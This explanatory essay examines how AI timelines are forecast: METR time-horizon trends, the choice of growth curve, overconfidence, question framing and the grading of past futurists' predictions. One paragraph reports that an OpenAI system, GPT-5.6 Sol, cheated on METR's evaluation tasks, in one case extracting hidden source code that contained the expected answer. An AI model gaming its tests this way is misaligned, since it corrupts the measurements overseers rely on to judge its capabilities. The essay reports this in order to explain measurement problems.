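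*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts by experts and by models against the costs of six energy technologies observed in 2019. Some of the models extrapolated cost over time, as Farmer and Lafond did. Others used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The models' medians were closer to the observed costs than the experts' were, and their ranges were better at capturing those costs. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

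Every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. Six technologies that went through the same changes provide fewer than six independent tests, so the experts' worse performance is suggestive but not conclusive.

Agreement between two extrapolations is weak evidence that either is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the errors of Moore's and Wright's laws and finds that they have the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so the two forecasts will usually agree even when both are wrong.

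### METR's time horizons

Forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon more often than any other AI trend. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the system's success rate against the time people took. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the AI works, and the AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

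Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists METR's estimates of the length of tasks that leading systems can complete: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), about 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024.

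METR estimated that the next leader, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The table starts from 16 hours and shows how long the trend takes to reach three longer horizons.

| Horizon | Doublings needed | Days, doubling every 89 days | Days, doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 301 | 663 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 620 | 1,365 |
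| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 916 | 2,016 |

Counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, the earliest of these dates is in March 2027 and the latest in November 2031. The longest wait is 6.7 times the shortest. The slower doubling time multiplies the wait by 2.2, and a horizon of ten work-years instead of a work-month multiplies it by 3.0. So more of the spread comes from uncertainty about which horizon matters than from uncertainty about how fast the horizon grows. Better measurements of AI systems will narrow the uncertainty about growth but may do little to settle which horizon matters.

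Forecasters also have to choose a required success rate. According to figures in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread (tdo, 2025), METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, a gap of about two and a half doublings. If the gap stays that size, requiring 80% success delays every date in the table by 220 to 480 days.

Even the starting point is hard to establish. On its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. This is because only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports. To find a system's limit, METR needs tasks that the system fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the confidence interval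 for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 330 days of progress at the fast rate and 730 at the slow one.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how it treated such runs, and METR considered none of these values reliable.

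Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough estimate of the error that would remain even if the starting measurement were perfect. Doubling every 196 days means growing by 1.29 a year in natural logarithms. Their relation between the speed of improvement and the noise, K, would put K at about 1 for that growth rate. This extrapolates beyond their data, because even DNA sequencing, their fastest-improving technology, improved by only 0.84 a year. With seven yearly changes since 2019, the standard error three years ahead is K√(3 + 9/7), or about 2.1K.

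The central forecast for three years ahead is about 770 hours. One standard error on either side gives a range of about 100 to 6,100 hours, or from less than a work-month to three work-years. METR's series may well be steadier than K = 1 implies, but halving K still leaves a range of about 270 to 2,200 hours, before allowing for correlated shocks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the systems were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI,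 its staff found none of the designs useful.

### The choice of curve

All the dates above assume exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time. METR compared this with a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date. For systems released between 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either.

METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. Fitting one to early data wouldn't work anyway, because tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling from the data, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

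The AI Futures Project had a public argument about curves after it released *AI 2027*. The original timeline model gave substantial weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T days, n doublings take 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) days, and infinitely many take 10T. With a first doubling of 196 days, the horizon passes every finite length within 1,960 days. An exponential that starts at the same speed takes 2,016 days to reach ten work-years.

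In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing in part that a curve of this kind makes the answer almost independent of how capable AI is today. The arithmetic supports this, because if the first doubling takes 196 days, the horizon reaches infinity within 1,960 days whether it starts at one minute or 16 hours. The result depends heavily on the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time, which the modellers chose by judgement, and titotal argued that the historical data gave little reason to prefer their curve to many others.

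The modellers expected some acceleration because a system that can carry out a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take several. Also, an AI that matches people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point before AI reaches that level. This is a reasonable case for an eventually superexponential curve, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or that each doubling should take 10% less time.

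Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the work, but still considered superexponential growth a serious possibility. By the end of 2025 the group had replaced the model with one that gave later dates. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher has since published a simplified version of the new model to estimate when AI will automate nearly all AI research.

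Events have not settled the argument. In August 2025 a reader of tdo's thread pointed out that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. The reader called this strong evidence against the superexponential model. Fifteen months later Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged from METR's study of Anthropic that AI research was speeding up several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.) Both could be right, because *AI 2027* could have been too fast on task length and too slow on the pace of research.

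A fairer way to choose a curve is to test which one best predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* applies this test to four measures of AI ability and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's time horizon. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

But a trend that has steepened once won't necessarily keep steepening. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in the horizon at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. AI companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their computing power, they can no longer increase that spending as quickly.

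### What the trend leaves out

Ord makes a broader version of this point about inputs. Computing power for AI has grown quickly partly because companies spent more each year and took over chip-making capacity that used to serve other customers. Neither can go on indefinitely, and new factories take years to build. The supply of human writing is also limited, since each year's new books and scientific papers add little to what already exists.

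Progress can require enormous increases in inputs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described a scaling relationship where each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. A millionfold increase takes ten years if computing power quadruples every year, and twenty if it only doubles. A trend plotted against time doesn't show this dependence, because it looks the same whether each step takes little computing power or ever more of it.

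Ord also objects that even a perfect extrapolation of METR's trend would leave open which horizon corresponds to AGI. AI systems have repeatedly gone from poor to near-perfect scores on a test that many people thought would be the last, and then another missing ability became apparent. There may be one such ability left, or ten. His example is mathematics, where people once spent about half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators took over that work, and software later took over much of the algebra. AI is now taking over proofs, but mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and invent new branches of their subject.

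In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Its tasks are scored automatically, rarely penalize mistakes, and never require dealing with other people. He also argues that the human completion times used to set the scale come from a biased sample of too few people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* likewise rejects the popular reading of the 2025 paper as a forecast of AGI within five years.

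METR accepts much of this. It warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that AI agents do much worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

How much this delays AGI depends on whether messy work follows the same trend with a lag. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though the horizons differ in length. If the doubling time is the same, a field whose horizon is a tenth as long is 3.3 doublings behind, which is between 10 and 21 months. On that assumption, Witkin's objection delays the forecast dates but doesn't refute the forecast. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, the gap widens every year and the coding trend is a poor guide to progress in judgement. Reinforcement learning gives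 some reason to expect this slower improvement, because it works best where a computer can check the answer. Ord gives the example of an AI that would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one this way.

The strongest reply to these doubts is that people who expected METR's trend to fade have so far been wrong. Doubling times since 2024 are shorter than the long-run average, and some careful forecasters have been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. About two months later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

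METR's study of Anthropic also weakens the argument from inputs. It estimates that the pace of progress has doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (80,000 Hours, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*), and rules out extra computing power as the source. If AI now does a large part of the research, progress could stay fast even after spending levels off. Outsiders have limited means of checking AI's share of the research, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of it.

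They would also have trouble seeing the acceleration for themselves. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who plots only public systems can argue for a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The faster trend becomes clear only when the plot includes systems that Anthropic has not released.

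## How forecasts become too confident

A forecaster with a good base rate and a realistic model of trend errors still has to turn them into probabilities, and people usually end up more certain than they should be. They give ranges that are too narrow, believe detailed stories too readily, trust their own arguments too much, and change their answers when the question is worded differently. Readers and journalists then often reduce the forecast to a single date, dropping whatever uncertainty was left.

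### Ranges that are too narrow

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three different mistakes, which Don Moore and Paul Healy separated in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008). A student who gets five questions right on a ten-question quiz and believes she got seven has overestimated her performance. Overplacement is wrongly thinking she beat most of her classmates. Overprecision is being too sure of an answer, for example if she insists that her score was seven or eight when she has no good reason to rule out five.

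Moore and Healy gave people quizzes of varying difficulty and found that overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others, and on easy quizzes the pattern reversed. Overprecision, or being too sure that one's answers are accurate, was more persistent. A forecaster who is modest about her ability can therefore still give ranges that are much too narrow.

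To measure overprecision, researchers ask people for 90% intervals, ranges that they think have a 90% chance of containing the true value, and count how many contain it. Moore and Healy report that typically fewer than half do. Training reduces overprecision but doesn't eliminate it. In experiments that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa published in 1982, 34% of the true values fell outside people's 98% intervals, when only 2% should have. After the same people saw their results and heard a long explanation of calibration, 19% of the true values still fell outside their intervals on new questions.

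Forecasts about AI have the same problem. In late 2024, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, such as whether they would be able to buy a robot that does laundry. In one question, he asked for a 90% interval for the share of contestants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. The intervals were so narrow that at most half of them could contain the correct answer, whatever it was (Carlini, 2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*).

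This shows overprecision before anyone knows the answer. If the respondents were calibrated, about 90% of their intervals would contain the correct value. On the contest question, no possible result lies inside more than half of the intervals, so at most half can be right whatever happens. That limit comes from one question, but Carlini saw overconfidence on all of them. He thinks it affects both people who expect AGI to cause mass unemployment and people who expect language models never to be useful. His respondents were volunteers, and some may have given a rough best guess instead of a true 90% interval. He doesn't appear to have scored their answers yet, and the earliest questions concern 2027.

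People may give narrow ranges partly because they want to be informative. In a 1995 study, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster showed people two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations, which the study gave as 159. Most preferred "140 to 150", which is wrong, to "50 to 300", which is right but almost useless. That preference is sensible in conversation, but a 90% interval needs to be wide enough to contain the answer nine times in ten.

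Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people give wider, better-calibrated ranges when they are asked for the low end and the high end in separate questions. A scoring rule can also discourage ranges that are too narrow without rewarding ranges too wide to be useful. The standard rule for a 90% interval adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which it misses the true value, and lower scores are better. Suppose the AI system in Carlini's question beats 99% of the other participants. An interval of 80 to 90% scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, an interval of 60 to 100% scores 40, and the safe answer of 0 to 100% scores 100.

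### Detailed scenarios

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each detail is one more thing that has to happen. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, and gave an average of 0.47%. But an invasion together with a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper.

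Tetlock reports a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to work through scenarios for Canada's future, in which Quebec either became independent or stayed. Imagining the scenarios in detail led the experts to raise the probabilities of many at once, until the total exceeded 100%. Flexible, eclectic thinkers, who had forecast better in his other tests, were the most affected, probably because they found it easiest to imagine many different futures.

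*AI 2027* is also a detailed scenario, which its authors intended as an illustration. One of them, Scott Alexander, gives a 25% chance in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. The chance that AI reaches that level by then and also follows the scenario's sequence of events must be lower.

A common way to avoid overconfidence in a vivid scenario is to break it into steps and multiply their probabilities. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it probably won't happen even though each step is likely.

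Multiplying probabilities can also produce a number that is far too low. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Giving Trump a 50% chance at each stage produced an overall chance of about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. The calculation kept his chance at 50% for every stage, even if he had survived the earlier ones. A single failed forecast doesn't prove the method is bad, but a candidate who gets through the early stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should go up. With a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, the overall chance is 16%.

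People who multiply steps also tend to forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. Suppose the five-step AI scenario is one of three independent routes to the same result, each with a 33% chance. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. Real routes to advanced AI share companies, chips and methods, so they are not independent. The combined chance would probably be lower than 70%, but it can't be below 33%.

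A forecaster can guard against both errors by first estimating the overall probability of the outcome, perhaps from a base rate. The forecaster then lists non-overlapping routes to the outcome, including one for routes nobody has thought of, and checks that their probabilities add up to the overall estimate. If they don't, the forecaster has to revise either the overall estimate or the probabilities of the routes.

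### Flaws in the argument itself

An argument can contain careful probabilities and still be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance was minuscule. But if their argument was mistaken, the number it produced said little about the real risk. The probability of an event X therefore has two parts:

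P(X) = P(X | sound) P(sound) + P(X | flawed) P(flawed)

P(sound) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(X | sound) is the probability of X if it is. The other two terms cover the case where the argument is flawed.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks the report has a 99% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 1 in 100 if it is flawed. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. Almost all of this comes from the chance that the report is flawed, so if a more precise calculation lowered the report's estimate to one in a billion, the overall estimate would still be about 1 in 10,000.

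A separate argument for the same conclusion would help much more. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 500,000. A mistaken assumption shared by both arguments would remove most of this benefit. The American scientists who tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954 expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Further calculations based on the same assumption would also have underestimated the yield.

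Near-certain predictions of disaster also become less extreme when a reader allows for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Suppose a reader gives their argument a 70% chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 99% if it is sound and 20% if it isn't. The total risk is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 75%, so the chance of survival rises from 1% to 25%. Replacing the 20% with Freitas-Groff's average base rate of 3.75% only lowers the total to 70%. The reader's confidence in the argument matters more. If the argument has only a 30% chance of being sound and the 20% stays the same, the total falls to 44%.

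Sceptics need to make the same adjustment. A sceptic might have an argument that, if sound, leaves only a 1% chance of AGI by 2040. If they think the argument is 80% likely to be sound and would otherwise put the chance at 40%, their overall forecast should be about 9%.

Forecasters already allow informally for the chance that their models are wrong. Brendan Halstead lowered the AI Futures Project's probabilities for an Automated Coder to 60% by 2030 and 80% by 2035. He could have reached those figures by assuming a 20% chance that the model was flawed and, if it was, a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Alexander leaves a 25% chance that AGI will arrive after 2045, partly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything" (Astral Codex Ten).

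The formula doesn't give the probability of a flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the rate at which journals retract scientific papers as a rough guide, but most AI forecasts are checked less than journal articles. Without a reliable estimate, someone could cite the vague possibility of a flaw to move any unwelcome forecast towards what they already believed. The objection is more persuasive when the person raising it identifies a doubtful assumption and explains what probability would be reasonable without it.

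### How wording changes the answer

The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers gave much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task, although the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts puts the two questions to different people, and acknowledges that the answers have been very different throughout its series of surveys.

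The survey has had four editions, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts carried out the last one in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The table shows the years by which the researchers' combined forecasts reach a 50% chance. Its figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio on the 2024 survey.

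| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Years away, tasks | Years away, occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 37 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 18 | 74 |

Researchers' answers are no more consistent than before, even though the gap between their dates for tasks and occupations has shrunk from 105 years to 56. In all three of these editions, the date for occupations was about four times as far away as the date for tasks. The gap shrank because researchers now expect both milestones sooner. Changes in wording are unlikely to explain the earlier dates, because almost all the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) are identical to those in the earlier editions.

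According to Portfolio, the survey researchers don't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that the word "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs that would be hard to automate, such as nurse or judge, while "every task" stays abstract. Different people also answer the two questions, so no one has to notice and resolve the conflict.

AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. It asks half of the respondents for probabilities at fixed years, and the other half for years at fixed probabilities. Each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and combine the distributions, and that both steps require judgement. If someone gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 30% within 40, the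 analyst's choice of curve determines when that person's forecast reaches 50%. Adamczewski recommends reporting a central range, 2048 to 2103 in his analysis, instead of a median year.

Wording also affects how worried researchers appear. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. Portfolio notes that the results are compatible, since the surveys used different samples and methods, and someone can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other problems day to day.

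A forecaster can reduce framing effects by answering several versions of the same question and reconciling the answers. Readers of a survey can't do this for the respondents, but they can treat the gap between the answers to different versions as part of the uncertainty. Quoting 2042 without 2098 omits most of the evidence in the AI Impacts survey of how unsettled the researchers' views are.

### Distributions reported as single dates

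Even after a forecaster has done this work, other people often report only one date. Ord argues in a Forethought article that this makes people seem to disagree more than they do. Those who worry about AI, and many who are excited by it, say it could transform the world within a few years. People with more conservative forecasts say 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both are true on Ord's distribution. He also worries that people will dismiss the forecasters, or their whole community, when a named year passes without such a change. He expects some of this in 2027, after the press coverage of *AI 2027*.

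The date a model gives when every input is set to its median may not be the median of the model's simulations. The AI Futures Project warns that the two sometimes differ significantly. For example, suppose AGI requires two stages of research, one after the other, and each independently takes 1, 2 or 10 years with equal probability. The median for each stage is 2 years, so a model run with median inputs gives 4 years. But the nine equally likely combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years, and their median is 11.

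Publishing three dates avoids much of the confusion and takes hardly any more space. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Readers can tell that he would not be very surprised if AGI arrived next year or if it still hadn't arrived in 2045.

### Whether disagreement calls for a broad distribution

Some forecasters commit to a narrow range. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in early 2025 that AI would amount to a new country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". By contrast, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

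Ord thinks that when intelligent, informed people go on disagreeing this much, everyone should hold a broad distribution. Anyone who holds a narrow one is assuming that a dissenter is very unlikely to see things more clearly, although between equals this happens half the time. The dissenters also come from many fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence. Many forecasters are already uncertain themselves. Ord found that every 80% interval in Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates was at least 50 years wide.

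How much this argument should change someone's forecast depends on how much weight the dissenters deserve. If one forecaster gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 10%, a person who trusts them equally should say 50%. A person who trusts the first forecaster four times as much as the second should say 74%.

People may not be equally well informed about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Some of this gap probably reflects inside knowledge, since staff can use systems that Anthropic hasn't released.

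But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and many staff will gain financially if they are right. Staff may also do work that suits AI unusually well. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of Anthropic staff say a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Someone whose job has changed that much could easily overestimate how soon AI will transform other jobs.

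The same pattern appears in other surveys. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts did in 71% of the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. It also reports that the AI Impacts survey probably includes too few researchers from those companies, because they now publish less in the conferences and journals it samples. The survey's average may therefore give too little weight to the people who have seen the newest systems.

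Some dissenters, however, know the evidence well. Forecasters from the research company FutureSearch studied the models behind *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and Lifland, then built their own versions. They still concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive, because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. Staff at an AI company may know more about research bottlenecks but have no special insight into what governments will do. The *AI 2027* team's forecasts moved towards FutureSearch's dates during 2025, then back in early 2026. FutureSearch now admits that many of the scenario's specific predictions, which had seemed far-fetched, look close to what has happened.

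Ord's argument depends less on treating forecasters as equals than he suggests. Suppose someone gives Amodei's 2025 view four times the weight of Erdil's and ignores the difference between their milestones. Erdil puts half of his probability after 2045, so his one-fifth of the weight gives at least a 10% chance of arrival after 2045. The combined 80% interval therefore extends to 2045 or later. Ruling out late dates would require giving Erdil's view almost no weight, and inside knowledge of current AI systems is not a strong enough reason to do that.

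A forecaster who gives some probability to every date runs the opposite risk: she never looks badly wrong, so she may stop paying attention to evidence. One test is whether her distribution changes when she learns something new. Suppose she gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2030, 35% in the 2030s and 40% later or never. She then learns that AI research has sped up. She judges this speedup to be four times as likely if AGI is coming before 2030, and twice as likely if it is coming in the 2030s, as it would be if AGI is coming later or never. Multiplying each probability by these factors and rescaling gives 48%, 33% and 19%. Her distribution is still broad, but keeping her old numbers would have meant ignoring evidence she considered informative.

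Ord notes that over five years the average Metaculus forecast for human-level AI went from about 50 years away to about 5, and that many people known for long timelines now expect it in 10 or 20 years. This shift counts against the idea that uncertainty has made forecasters ignore evidence, but it also suggests that many earlier forecasts gave too little probability to early dates. Someone who expects to move their forecast earlier again next year should move it now, because a forecast should include everything its author already expects to learn.

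Averaging in other people's opinions can also hide the disagreement that justified a broad distribution. If every forecaster moved towards the average before publishing, readers might mistake their similar forecasts for independent agreement. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing both their own estimate and one that takes other people's views into account. The AI Futures Project makes a similar distinction when it lists its models' results separately from its authors' overall forecasts, which adjust for what the models leave out.

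## What past forecasts got right and wrong

Measuring how accurate forecasters are requires comparing their forecasts with what happened, because knowing which mistakes they tend to make isn't enough. The longest records belong to futurists and science-fiction writers, who almost never gave probabilities, so their scores depend heavily on who grades them. Recent AI forecasts usually include probabilities and are easier to score, but they cover only a few years.

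### Grading predictions that are decades old

In *How feasible is long range forecasting* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy studied forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Forecasters often wrote too vaguely for anyone to judge, rarely said how confident they were, and sometimes predicted quantities that are hard to look up.

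Even a precise forecast can be hard to grade as right or wrong. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion. A strict grader would call the forecast wrong, while a lenient one would be impressed by an error of 4% after twenty years. A third might grade the predicted growth instead, which was about an eighth too high.

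### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky wanted to know how well people predict the future when they think about it seriously but aren't famous for getting it right. He chose to study the three best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. At his request, the consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of their nonfiction and graded hundreds of predictions, most of them about events at least 30 years away. By Karnofsky's count, Asimov and Clarke each got about half right and Heinlein about 35%.

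Karnofsky called this record "fine". Asimov impressed him most because many of his predictions were detailed and far from obvious. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good score and that he had to judge the difficulty of the predictions himself.

Software engineer and blogger Dan Luu published a much harsher assessment in 2022. He took his futurists from a Wikipedia list, so he didn't choose them for their accuracy either. Among those whose predictions were precise enough to score, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu gave them credit even when a prediction came true for a different reason than the one they gave. He blames their shallow knowledge of the subjects, their habit of applying one or two big ideas to everything, and their failure to learn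 from earlier misses.

Luu also found people with better records, though he picked them from memory and says this could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about technology in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and Luu gives him a score of 4.5 out of 9. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan usually waits for someone to make an unrealistic claim and then bets against it, so his record shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but this approach would rarely give early warning of a big change.

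Karnofsky's scores differ from Luu's partly because they used different scoring rules. Arb sorted predictions into clearly right, clearly wrong, and a middle group of ambiguous predictions and near misses. Karnofsky's percentages leave out the middle group. Luu leaves out the ambiguous predictions but counts near misses as wrong. He also doesn't grade claims that something "may well" happen or that an existing trend will continue, while Arb marked some claims of both kinds as right.

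These choices can more than double a score. A hypothetical futurist makes 100 predictions. Twenty are specific and right, 20 are near misses, 30 are wrong, 10 came true but were hedged or obvious, and 20 are too vague to grade.

| Grading rule | Right | Graded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses count as right | 50 | 80 | 63% |
| Near misses don't count at all | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Near misses count as wrong, and hedged or obvious claims don't count | 20 | 70 | 29% |

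The right rule for judging predictions depends on how someone will use them. A company deciding when to build a factory should count a prediction as a miss if the technology arrives ten years late. Someone deciding which technologies to study could still learn a lot from the same prediction.

The scoring rules don't explain the whole gap, however. Luu says that counting near misses as misses lowers the three writers' scores substantially but still leaves them well ahead of the futurists on his list, so some people do seem to be better at forecasting than others.

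Karnofsky expects modern AI forecasts to do better than those of science-fiction writers because forecasters now state probabilities, train their calibration and spend thousands of hours on the evidence. Luu replies that adding probabilities to a weak model doesn't make it accurate. His example is Cotra's computing-power model of transformative AI. By his account, it gives a 34% chance if computers never improve and 88% if computing power becomes free, and its estimate of future improvement didn't come from a hardware specialist. He is right that careful presentation can hide a guess. But both assumptions are extreme, so the range between them shows little about how much a reasonable correction would change the result. No one will be able to check how these forecasts did over 30 years until the 2050s.

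### Kurzweil's many scores

Several people have graded Kurzweil's predictions, so we can compare how different graders score the same forecaster. Kurzweil claims that 127 of his 147 predictions were correct, or 86%, including some that were off by a year or two. Luu graded a list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support of the 86%, and judged four of 59 correct.

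For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the forecasts for 2009 in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers, working separately, judged them much less accurate. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with the book's forecasts for 2019. These did worse, with 52% of ratings "false" and another 15% "weakly false", according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

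| Grader | Forecasts | Share right | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | His own list of 147 | 86% | Correct, or nearly so |
| Armstrong's first group | For 2009 | 42% | Ratings of true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's second group | For 2009 | 30% | The same |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | For 2019 | 24% | The same |
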